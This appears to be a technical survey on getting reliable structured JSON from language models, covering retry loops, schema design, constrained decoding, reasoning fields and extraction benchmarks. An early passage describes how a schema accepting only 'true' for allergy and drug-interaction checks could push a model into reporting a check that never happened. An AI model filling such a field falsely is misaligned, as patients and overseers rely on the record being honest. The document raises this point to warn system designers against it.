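| 0 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 | 29 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |

Some records keep failing validation because the schema doesn't allow the correct answer, and retrying can make such a record valid but false. One of the last ten failing records gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, a unit missing from the permitted list. If a model wrote "mg" instead, the record would pass validation but misstate the dose. Shen's schema also accepted only "true" in the fields for allergy and drug-interaction checks, so a model that wrote "false" would receive an error message pushing it to report a check that may not have happened.

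Results on programming tasks also favour a small number of retries. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o mini up to ten repairs, and the first three or four brought most of the improvement.

It is less clear that the model should see its error. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), which tested models on interactive search tasks, generating a new reply without mentioning the mistake worked better than explaining it, because models shown an invalid query often repeated it. But retrying with an unchanged prompt requires random sampling. Shen's models always picked the most probable token, so they would have produced much the same reply, and the repairs probably did come from the error messages. Verma included the error in every retry and so cannot separate its effect from that of trying again.

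### Where to put the definitions

A schema can describe each field in words, so the rule for the voltage could go there or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer sends ahead of the user's message). Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, moved identical text between the two. The models had to sort 48 short workplace messages into four types of argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The labels were invented words like "tomil", so the models could not guess their meaning. Lin tested ten configurations of six models, five times each, with the vendors' structured-output feature switched on.

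The table shows accuracy for the seven configurations with the most informative results. The other three scored at least 97.9% with either placement.

| Model | Definitions in schema (%) | Definitions in system prompt (%) | Correct system prompt, wrong schema (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 80.0 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 100 | 100 | 73.3 |
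| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 82.9 | 83.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 81.7 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 100 | 100 | 93.3 |

Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did clearly worse with the definitions in the schema, losing 12.5 and 11.3 points, or five or six messages out of 48. The result was repeatable across five runs of the same messages, but it might not hold for other messages.

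The last column comes from a test in which the schema assigned each definition to the wrong label. Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell to 7.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was mostly following the schema. GPT-5.5 had scored 100% with either placement when the definitions were correct, but it lost more than a quarter of its accuracy in this test.

A datasheet pipeline could have the same problem if someone corrects the voltage rule in the prompt but forgets the field description. Real discrepancies are usually smaller than the ones Lin tested, where every definition was wrong. Lin also found no reliable placement effect in tests with several fields, which are closer to the datasheet task. Keeping the prompt and the field description consistent therefore matters more than choosing between them, and the program can generate both from one file.

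Field names can act as instructions too. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) renamed a field from "steps" to a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. On the GSM8K word problems, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%. A name like `max_operating_voltage_v` is safer than `voltage`, but a developer should rerun the tests after renaming a field.

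The prompt should contain the schema even when software enforces it. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on extracting records from 995 messages, such as sick-leave requests.

| Where the schema appeared | Fully correct records | Outright failures |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, with an example | 7,791 | 1,597 |
| Enforcement setting only | 6,129 | 135 |
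| Both, with an example in the prompt | 7,646 | 18 |

Enforcement nearly eliminated outright failures but did not increase the number of fully correct records. With the prompt alone, the failures came mainly from the small Phi-3 models.

### A reasoning field before the answer

Lin's most useful change was to add a required text field for reasoning before the label. The definitions stayed in the schema. Accuracy rose by 15 to 24 points in all five configurations that had room to improve:

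| Model | Label only (%) | Reasoning field, then label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 80.0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 82.9 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 81.7 | 99.2 |

The reasoning field has to come before the label, since reasoning written after the label cannot change it. The software must also keep the fields in that order, which Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* says the API does for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

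Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.5 points from the field even with reasoning mode on, so developers should not assume that a reasoning model makes the field unnecessary. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports a similar benefit on logic puzzles, where GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4 to 13 points higher with structured templates than in free text.

In the datasheet record, `voltage_note` comes after the voltage, so the model can only use it to justify a number it has already written. Moving the note before the voltage makes the model list the 5.5 V and 6.5 V limits before choosing one.

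### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

A stronger model can also look for the format rules that a weaker one needs. *When Correct Isn't Usable* introduces AloLab, a program in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews another model's replies and rewrites that model's system prompt to prevent recurring faults. Each run rewrites the prompt three times and keeps the version that scores best on validation questions. The table shows the share of GSM8K replies that were both correct and valid JSON.

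| Model | Simple hand-written prompt (%) | AloLab prompt, mean of five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 95.2 |

The two zero scores arose because the parser rejected replies wrapped in code fences. With a more tolerant parser, the researchers found correct answers in 88.4% of Gemma's replies to the hand-written prompt and 95.7% of GPT-4o's, slightly more than AloLab achieved. For these two models, a few lines of parsing code would have raised the scores as much as the optimisation did.

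AloLab was more useful on the MATH competition problems, whose answers often contain LaTeX backslashes. JSON treats a backslash as a special character, so many of Llama's replies were invalid. AloLab had the model write plain text such as `sqrt(5)` instead, which raised the share of replies that were both correct and valid JSON from 8.5% to 39.0%. Datasheets can cause the same kind of error. If the model types the inch mark in "0.1″ pitch" as a plain quotation mark and doesn't escape it, the JSON string ends early.

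The rewriting is sometimes unreliable. Two of five runs for Qwen on MATH produced almost no usable replies, because the model doubled its backslashes and the parser did not recognise them. When Claude 3 Haiku replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the rewriter, Llama's average on GSM8K dropped to 61.0%, and three of five runs ended below 50%. A developer should run the optimiser several times and compare the winning prompt with a simple one on new data.

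### The datasheet extractor revised

The following part of the schema puts the evidence first and gives the model an honest way to report a missing value:

```
"voltage_note": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "List each supply-voltage limit in the text and its type."
},
"max_operating_voltage_v": {
  "type": ["number", "null"],
  "description": "Top of the recommended range, never the absolute maximum. Null if the text gives no recommended limit."
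}
```

The note no longer has a length limit, because the validator shouldn't reject a correct voltage over a verbose explanation. If the database column holds only 60 characters, the program can store a shortened copy there and keep the full note in its log. Part numbers need separate rules for permitted characters and for length, so that the error message shows which rule failed. The prompt should state every rule that the validator enforces. In Verma's experiment, GPT-4o mini's only incomplete run failed on the one check that the prompt had left out.

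The parser can safely remove a code fence that surrounds the entire reply, as long as it logs the fence and then validates the contents. If the reply contains two different records, the parser should reject it, because taking the first would be a guess.

When a part number is too long, the retry message could read:

```
The record has one error.
part_number: 34 characters, but the limit is 20.
Correct this field using the datasheet text. Leave all other fields unchanged.
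If no valid value fits the text, return the record unchanged.
```

The final line gives the model an alternative to inventing a part number. The program should then compare the new record with the old one. A person should look at the datasheet if the voltage changed while the model was correcting a part number, or if the record still fails after two or three retries. If several records keep failing with the same fault, the schema probably needs to change.

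## Forcing the format during generation

The retry loop checks a reply only after it is complete and rejects it if the format is wrong. Constrained decoding prevents the error by blocking, at each generation step, every token that would break the format. Vendors sell it as "structured outputs". It eliminates code fences and missing fields, but researchers have disputed since 2024 whether it makes the answers less accurate.

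### One masked step

The software first turns the schema into a state machine, a set of states that each permit only certain next characters. The voltage field in the revised datasheet schema takes a number or null, so part of its machine works like this:

1. After the colon that follows `"max_operating_voltage_v"`, the machine permits a digit, a minus sign or the start of `null`.
2. After a digit, it permits another digit, a decimal point or the end of the field.
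3. After a decimal point, it permits only a digit.

Formats with unlimited nesting also need a stack, which records the brackets that are still open. Since one token can contain several characters, the software works out which whole tokens fit each state. The model computes its probabilities as usual. The software then sets the forbidden ones to zero, which is called masking, and divides the rest by their sum Z:

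p_masked(token) = p(token) / Z for permitted tokens, and 0 for all others

In this invented example, the model is about to write the QV3318's voltage, and only four tokens have any probability:

| Next token | Value it leads to | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5` | 5.5 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| `6` | 6.5 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| `"` | "5.5 V" | 0.20 | 0 |
| `null` | null | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The quotation mark would start a string, so the software blocks it, and Z is 0.80. The record will now load, but the probability of the wrong value, 6.5 V, has risen from 0.24 to 0.30. The schema permits any number, so the correct voltage is still twice as likely as the wrong one.

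Masking also checks only the next token. Suppose a package field permits "SOT-23" and "QFN-16". The model starts with "SOT" 40% of the time and always continues with "-23". It starts with "QFN" the other 60% of the time, then continues with "-16" in 10% of those cases and with "-24", which the schema forbids, in the rest. Without masking, 40% of all answers are SOT-23 and 6% are QFN-16. With masking, 60% are QFN-16, because the software blocks "-24" only after the model has written "QFN". *Grammar-aligned decoding*, a family of methods that *The Format Tax* describes, aims to choose among complete valid outputs in proportion to the model's own probabilities, which would make SOT-23 the answer 87% of the time. Computing those probabilities exactly is impractical for real formats, so the methods approximate them.

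### What the vendors guarantee

OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but not any particular fields. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a mode whose output matches the developer's schema exactly. The company combined masking with extra training on complicated schemas. In OpenAI's own test, a new GPT-4o model in this mode matched the schema every time, while an older GPT-4 model matched it less than 40% of the time. The test measured only format and didn't separate the effects of masking and training.

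The guarantee has exceptions. According to OpenAI, a reply may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its token limit partway through the record. The program therefore has to check why generation stopped before it parses the reply.

OpenAI's mode also supports only part of JSON Schema. Every field must be required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to let it be null. The schema must forbid extra fields and can nest objects no more than ten levels deep. Number ranges, text patterns and limits on the number of list items are supported, but not for fine-tuned models. For ordinary strings, the documentation lists constraints on pattern and format, such as dates, but not on maximum length.

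Anthropic also promises valid JSON with the right types and all required fields, through constrained decoding, but Claude's mode supports fewer limits than OpenAI's. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists numerical and string-length constraints as unsupported. A schema that caps temperatures at 200 °C could therefore restrict generation on an OpenAI model but not on Claude. Anthropic's Python library validates the response after generation, and a developer who calls the API directly should do the same.

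### The cost of asking for a format

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models solved reasoning tasks less accurately when they had to reason inside a JSON schema. The company dottxt, which develops the constrained-decoding library Outlines, objected in a blog post that the comparison with unconstrained runs was unfair. If the two runs use different prompts, the difference in accuracy could come from the prompt, the masking or both.

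*The Format Tax* separates these causes by comparing free text, a prompt that requests a format, and the same prompt with masking. Its reasoning tests covered six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones. The models attempted competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. All four formats left room for reasoning before the answer, and the models' separate reasoning modes were off.

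The table averages the published JSON results over the three tasks.

| Model | Accuracy in free text (%) | Change when the prompt requests JSON (points) | Change when software also enforces it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −8.3 | −12.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −5.3 | −9.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −5.9 | −7.4 |
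| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +1.9 | +4.3 |

For the open models, requesting JSON lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 2.1. Most of the loss therefore occurred before the software blocked any tokens. Across all four formats, 72 of the 144 combinations of open model, task, format and masking setting were significantly less accurate than free text, and four were significantly more accurate.

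The format seems to interfere with the reasoning. The structured answer was shorter than the free-text one in 71% of cases, and answers went from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. About a quarter of the correct free-text answers became wrong in a structured format. Some of these changes are ordinary variation, because the models answered each question once per condition with random sampling, and the researchers did not compare two free-text runs.

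The measured loss depended on the scoring method here too. The average loss on the mathematics test was 10.1 points when a rule-based program scored the answers and 6.6 points when a model judge did, which recognised correct answers in unfamiliar markup.

The three newer closed models lost little or nothing when asked for a format, so the loss is not inherent to structured output. However, when OpenAI's software enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics accuracy fell by 59 points, and the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained it only for enforced JSON.

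These figures probably overstate the risk for datasheets. The tasks needed long reasoning, and the researchers expect simpler extraction to lose less. They also did not test open models above 32 billion parameters or the largest closed models.

### Recovering the lost accuracy

If the format interferes with reasoning, the model should do better when it reasons first. *The Format Tax* tested this in two ways on the open models. In the first, the model answered in free text, then converted that answer into the required format in a separate call. Compared with writing the formatted answer in one pass, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. The second test switched on the models' reasoning mode, which raised accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11.

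The second call did more than reformat the free text. Qwen3-8B's score on the science questions was about 7 points higher after the second call than before it. The second call may have completed unfinished answers, corrected wrong ones or made correct ones easier for the scoring program to find. Since a formatter that can correct a wrong voltage can also change a correct one, a pipeline should compare the formatted output with the original text.

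### Why a mask cannot hide a correct answer

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions masking cannot lower accuracy. Hold the prompt x and the model's reasoning R fixed, and suppose that the schema permits the correct answer y*, which consists of T tokens. Without masking, its probability P(y* | x, R) is the product of its tokens' probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T. Masking divides each factor by the total probability of the tokens permitted at that step:

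P_masked(y* | x, R) = (p₁ / Z₁) × … × (p_T / Z_T) = P(y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × … × Z_T)

Every Z is greater than 0 and at most 1, so dividing by it raises the probability or leaves it unchanged. In the voltage example, if the first token determines the number, the correct answer's probability rises from 0.48 to 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. If the model assigns no probability to forbidden tokens, every Z is 1 and the mask has no effect.

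This holds even for the package field, where masking favours QFN-16 far too much but SOT-23 stays at 40%, the same as without a mask. Masking turns the other 60% from mostly unusable answers into valid ones.

### Where the proof stops applying

In the proof, an answer is correct only if it is in the required format. Suppose, however, that the program that reads the voltage can convert "5.5 V" to 5.5. Without masking, the probability of a usable correct answer is then 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68. Masking lowers it to 0.60, so a tolerant parser can be better than a mask.

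This difference explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. *The Format Tax* counts a correct answer even when the format is broken. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy measured this way fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Nguyen and colleagues reject a correct record if it is inside a code fence. On the GSM8K word problems, enforcing JSON raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 0% to 86.7%, because only 0.2% of its unconstrained replies were readable. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose only from 91.2% to 91.9%, as 98.2% of its replies were already readable.

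The schema must also allow the correct answer. If the voltage field accepts only numbers and the datasheet gives no recommended limit, the model cannot output the correct null and has to make up a voltage. A range that is too narrow can also produce a wrong value. If the maximum is 60, a model that would otherwise write 65 might write 6.5. A validator that checks the range after generation would have reported an error, so limits that could be wrong belong in the validator rather than the mask.

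Restricting the output can help when every correct answer meets the restriction. One of the paper's tasks asks for the last letters of four names, so the researchers restricted the answer to exactly four letters. One model listed o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya", and the restriction made it supply the missing letter. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely before answering, the restriction raised its accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%.

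The no-harm result still holds under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. If the model would have written the correct, permitted answer without a mask, each token of that answer was already the most probable one, and it remains so after the mask removes the forbidden tokens. But a higher probability does not guarantee a better output. If the model had given `6` a higher probability than `5` in the voltage example, greedy decoding would have produced 6.5 V with or without the mask.

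The schema should also use the same labels as the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues had four small Qwen models classify film reviews as positive or negative. Enforcing those two labels barely changed accuracy. When the prompt still specified them but the software allowed only words such as "favorable" and "disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

The proof's most important condition is that the reasoning stays fixed. When the model reasons inside the JSON record, both the prompt and the mask can change that reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could raise or lower accuracy. The proof therefore does not justify a schema that makes a model answer before it reasons.

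### Small models

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models small enough to run on a phone or an ordinary computer: Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B. The artificial tasks covered arithmetic, logic, text manipulation, tool use and object tracking. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of schema-valid replies from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

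Whether enforcement helped with arithmetic depends on what counts as success. With JSON requested only in the prompt, 32.2% of replies contained the right number, but only 3.3% had it in a usable record. With enforcement, both figures were 5.3%. The models gave far fewer correct answers with enforcement, but a program that accepted only valid records would have received slightly more of them.

Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task in which Qwen2.5 1.5B had to produce a meeting request. Without enforcement, all 200 replies fit the schema and 91.5% had the right details. With enforcement, all 200 still fit the schema, but only 48.0% had the right details. In 102 of the 104 wrong replies, only the duration was wrong. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one, which a calendar program would accept.

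Masking alone should not have caused this drop if the prompt was the same and the mask permitted everything the validator accepted, so one of those conditions probably failed. The printed prompt template does not name the required fields, yet every unenforced reply contained them, which suggests that the prompt for those replies included more than the template. The software may also have forced a field order or spacing that the validator did not require. Either way, a developer who turns on enforcement should recheck the values, even if every record was valid before.

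The effect did not hold for every model, as SmolLM2 became more accurate with enforcement because its unenforced records were so poor. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5 3B, still fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. SmolLM2's results also differed between vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running models, so the choice of serving software should be part of the test.

### When the right answer is no answer

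A mask can make a model less likely to answer that nothing fits, even when the schema allows that answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each request listed ten tools. In 200 requests, one of the tools was suitable, and in another 200 the correct reply was "None".

Enforcement in this task restricts the model to the tool names and "None", and also stops the reply after one line. Lee separated the two effects by adding a middle condition that only stopped the reply after one line. The table shows the change in accuracy on requests that no tool could handle.

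| Model and language | One-line limit (points) | Restricting the words (points) | Both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

A test that compared only free and enforced output would have shown almost no effect for the smallest model in Korean, because a large loss and a large gain cancelled out. The gain came mostly from repaired formatting. Across the experiment, restricting the words turned 698 wrong replies into a correct "None", and 545 of those replies had previously contained no readable answer.

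When a tool was suitable, enforcement raised accuracy for every model in both languages, by 10 to 63 points. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, since Lee marked any reply that named two tools as wrong, and free replies could do that more easily. An average over all requests would still have hidden the loss of accuracy in the "None" cases.

The datasheet extractor could fail in the same way. If a model tends to report a missing limit with a sentence, the mask blocks that sentence and redistributes its probability among null and the possible numbers. Even when the schema permits null and the prompt asks for it, the developer should measure accuracy separately on datasheets where null is correct.

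### Choosing a method for the datasheet task

The developer can leave the output free, enforce the record's format in one pass, or have the model reason first and format the answer in a second call. Reasoning and formatting can also fit in a single reply if the software switches the mask on only when the reasoning ends. Nguyen and colleagues compared the versions on GSM8K, enforcing the JSON format and permitted answer range in each. They used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, for the second call.

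| Model | Reasoning inside the JSON (%) | Free reasoning, then JSON in the same reply (%) | Free reasoning, then JSON in a second call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4 | 75.8 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9 | 93.9 | 92.6 |

Reasoning first in the same reply raised accuracy by 12.4 and 6.0 points for the two weakest models and by 2 points or less for the stronger ones. Using a second call scored slightly lower than the single reply for every model, and for Qwen3-8B it scored below reasoning inside the JSON. Switching on the mask late added fewer than 15 tokens to a reply, while a second call nearly doubled the total token count.

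Free output with a tolerant parser is enough when the model almost always returns readable JSON and the program can retry when it doesn't. It is also the baseline for the other methods, because it shows which values the model gives when its output is unrestricted.

One-pass enforcement is a sensible first choice for a recent closed model, since the datasheet schema already puts `voltage_note` before the voltage. That field order did not fully protect the open models in *The Format Tax*, so a developer using one of them should also test the reasoning mode or the delayed mask.

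A separate formatting call makes most sense when the first two methods lose accuracy on fields that need calculation or judgement, or when the serving software cannot delay the mask. The first call might return text stating that the recommended range is 2.5 V to 5.5 V, that 6.5 V is an absolute maximum, and that the answer is 5.5 V. The second call should receive this text with an instruction to copy the stated answers and use null for any that are missing. If the first call's output ends with one labelled line per field, ordinary code can build the record instead, which avoids the risk of a second call changing a number.

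## Extracted data that fits the schema but is wrong

Enforcing a schema controls the form of a record, not its content. Suppose the revised datasheet extractor returns this record for the QV3318:

```
{"part_number": "QV3318",
 "voltage_note": "Recommended input 2.5 V to 5.5 V; absolute maximum 6.5 V.",
 "max_operating_voltage_v": 6.5,
 "min_temp_c": -40, "max_temp_c": 125, "rohs_compliant": true}
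```

Every field is present and has the right type, and the note describes both limits correctly. But the voltage field holds the absolute maximum, 6.5 V, when it should hold 5.5 V. Texas Instruments warns in its datasheets that an absolute maximum rating does not imply that the part works at that voltage. An engineer who searched the finished table for parts that run on 6 V would find the QV3318 and might build it into a circuit where it does not work reliably.

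A record can pass or fail at four levels. The table leaves out the free-text note and counts the other five fields.

| Voltage in the reply | Parses | Schema-valid | Fields right | Whole record right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `5,5` | no | no | not counted | no |
| `"5.5 V"` | yes | no | not counted | no |
| `6.5` | yes | yes | 4 of 5 | no |
| `5.5` | yes | yes | 5 of 5 | yes |

Value accuracy is the share of fields whose content matches the correct answer, so it is 80% for the third record. Software can run the first two tests on every reply. The last two require correct answers, which a developer has for a test set but not for new datasheets.

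### From right fields to right records

If a record has m fields and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected share of records with no errors is pᵐ. When each field is right 98% of the time, about 82% of ten-field records and 67% of twenty-field records are entirely correct.

Without independence, ten fields at 98% can give anything from 80% to 98% perfect records. The low figure applies if no record contains more than one error, and the high figure if all the errors fall in the same 2% of records. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, give the exact formula:

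P(record right) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

Here qᵢ is the probability that field i is right when all the earlier fields are right. A model that has read one limit from the correct column of a table will probably read the next from the correct column too, so the later q values tend to be higher than p.

In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 extract fields from receipts and two sets of forms. Among the fields that a confidence filter accepted, errors clustered within documents so strongly that 100 fields gave about as much information about the error rate as 40 to 55 independent ones would.

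One misunderstanding can also cause errors in many fields. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a report of investment holdings with several later amendments. Under a note on page 2, one type of amendment replaces all earlier tables. A model that missed this rule and used the original table would get 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong.

Even when errors cluster, small error rates per field can ruin many records. Petrov and colleagues tested models on insurance claims, ten times each. A claim contains several objects, such as the policy and the incident, each with several fields. F1 here combines the share of extracted fields that are right with the share of expected fields that the model found.

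| Model | Fields (F1, %) | Objects fully right (%) | Claims fully right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 97.2 | 89.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 96.4 | 84.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6 | 83.3 | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 83.6 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 79.2 | 34.0 |

Gemini beat Opus 4.7 by only 0.6 points on fields but by 19 points on whole claims, so a buyer who compared only the field scores would think the models were interchangeable.

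Petrov and colleagues sell a memory system that extracts fields in stages and retries those that fail a check. They calculate that if each of 20 fields has a 97% chance of being right, 54% of records will be perfect after one pass, rising to 98% if every wrong field gets a second attempt. This assumes that the check detects every wrong field, but a schema check would accept a wrong value such as 6.5 V. Their system got 50.0% of claims fully right, or 62.7% with a second model judging the output. The second figure is the best in their comparison, but it is only one point above Gemini's, a difference well within the variation between runs.

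### Valid records with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) is the broadest comparison of validity and accuracy. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. The texts were Wikipedia paragraphs and transcripts of PDF pages and meetings. Since the models never received images or sound, the scores do not depend on their ability to process either. The table shows the model with the highest value accuracy on each source.

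| Source | Records | Best model | Schema-valid (%) | Value accuracy (%) | Perfect records (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 52.6 |
| Page transcripts | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5 | 67.2 | 11.3 |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 23.7 | under 1 |

GPT-5.4 ranked first overall. Its output was schema-valid 99.3% of the time and its value accuracy was 79.8%, but only 46.9% of its records were perfect. These figures mostly reflect the Wikipedia questions, which carry about 93% of the weight, and the share of perfect records excludes the meetings.

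Strict scoring accounts for some of the missing accuracy. A value counts only if it matches the reference exactly, so "United States" scores zero where the answer is "American", and a list in a different order can score zero on every item. The rules for the Wikipedia questions are even stricter. If a model leaves out one of ten expected values, the structure falls just below the required match, so the other nine score zero too.

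The examples of failed values include both real errors and harmless differences. One model changed a target age of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", which nobody in the meeting had said. Another wrote "First of December" for "December 1st". Singh and colleagues do not count the failures of each kind, but they also report a softer score that gives credit for shared words. It raises GPT-5.4's result from 82.5% to 88.7% on Wikipedia text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 23.7% to 46.4% on meetings. Strict matching therefore explains part of the poor result on meetings, though probably not most of it.

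Invalid records also score zero, which affects the ranking. On page transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a value accuracy of 55.9%, below Gemma's 67.2%, but only 78.6% of Gemini's replies were valid. Dividing each accuracy by the model's share of valid replies gives about 71% for Gemini and 68% for Gemma. Gemma may have led because more of its replies were valid, not because it extracted values more accurately, although Gemini's valid replies may have come from easier pages.

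The researchers switched reasoning off wherever the vendor allowed it, and Lin's experiment with a reasoning field suggests that this lowered some scores. The researchers also ranked their own company's model, Interfaze-Beta, but it came only sixth. Schema enforcement did little to correct the content. When it was switched on for three models on the meeting transcripts, value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

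### When the score is not value accuracy

Some widely quoted results measure whether models produce valid records, not whether the values in those records are correct. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 35 PDF documents in February 2026. None of the six models produced a valid record for any of the seven company financial reports, which used a schema with 369 fields.

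The models failed on format. A correct record ran to about 24,000 tokens, and many replies were empty or had misplaced commas. The result shows that these models could not write such a long record in one reply, but it does not measure how well they read the reports. A developer with a schema that large could split it into smaller ones.

On sports results, 90% of the replies were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Each correct record had about four fields outside its lists, and the rest of the content was in nested lists of athletes. Ferguson and colleagues explain that their scoring penalised differences in the structure of those lists even when most of the individual values were right, so the low pass rate does not mean that seven in eight values were wrong.

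A lenient score can make extracted data look more accurate than it is. In LLMStructBench, Tenckhoff and colleagues' test with 995 workplace messages, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B each had a field-level score of 0.96, yet only about 52% of each model's records were fully correct. The records contained 6.4 values on average. If 4% of the values had been wrong, there would have been about 0.26 errors per record, so at least 74% of the records would have been fully correct. More than 4% of the values must therefore have been wrong. The score gives partial credit for text that resembles the right answer, and a quarter of it depends only on whether the field names are present.

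Once a model reliably supplies every field, wrong values become the main problem. For the DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 billion parameters or more, at most 0.3% of the imperfect records lacked a field, while 96% to 98% contained a wrong value.

Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that prompting strategy matters more than model size. Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because most of the gap between the five strategies comes from one that never showed the model the schema. That strategy asked the software for JSON, but the model had to guess the field names. It produced 2,271 fully correct records across all models, while the other four each produced between 6,129 and 7,791.

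Model size mattered a great deal among the smallest models but much less beyond them. With the schema and an example in the prompt, the document score was 0.10 for Gemma 3 1B, 0.49 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for Gemma 3 27B. Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.40 and Qwen3 32B scored 0.39. The practical advice is to avoid the very smallest models, then compare the rest on the actual task.

### Valid orders that a restaurant should refuse

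A wrong value does more harm when a program acts on it immediately. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) introduced OrderBench, a set of 300 restaurant orders that a model must convert to JSON. For each order, the model must accept it, ask for clarification or refuse it for safety reasons. A complete success requires the right decision and an exact match on every item, quantity, size, change and stated dietary need.

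Li counts it as an unsafe acceptance when the model accepts something the kitchen should not make, such as a dish with an ingredient the customer is allergic to or an item not on the menu. All of these errors occurred in five of the ten categories, which contain 150 orders per model. The table shows the results with schema enforcement on.

| Model | Schema-valid (%) | Complete success (%) | Unsafe acceptances in 150 risky orders |
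|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 | 81.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 36.0 | 25 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 | 30.7 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 2.0 | 125 |

One customer mentioned a peanut allergy and ordered satay noodles, and Gemma accepted the order. Another asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and Qwen put avocado in both.

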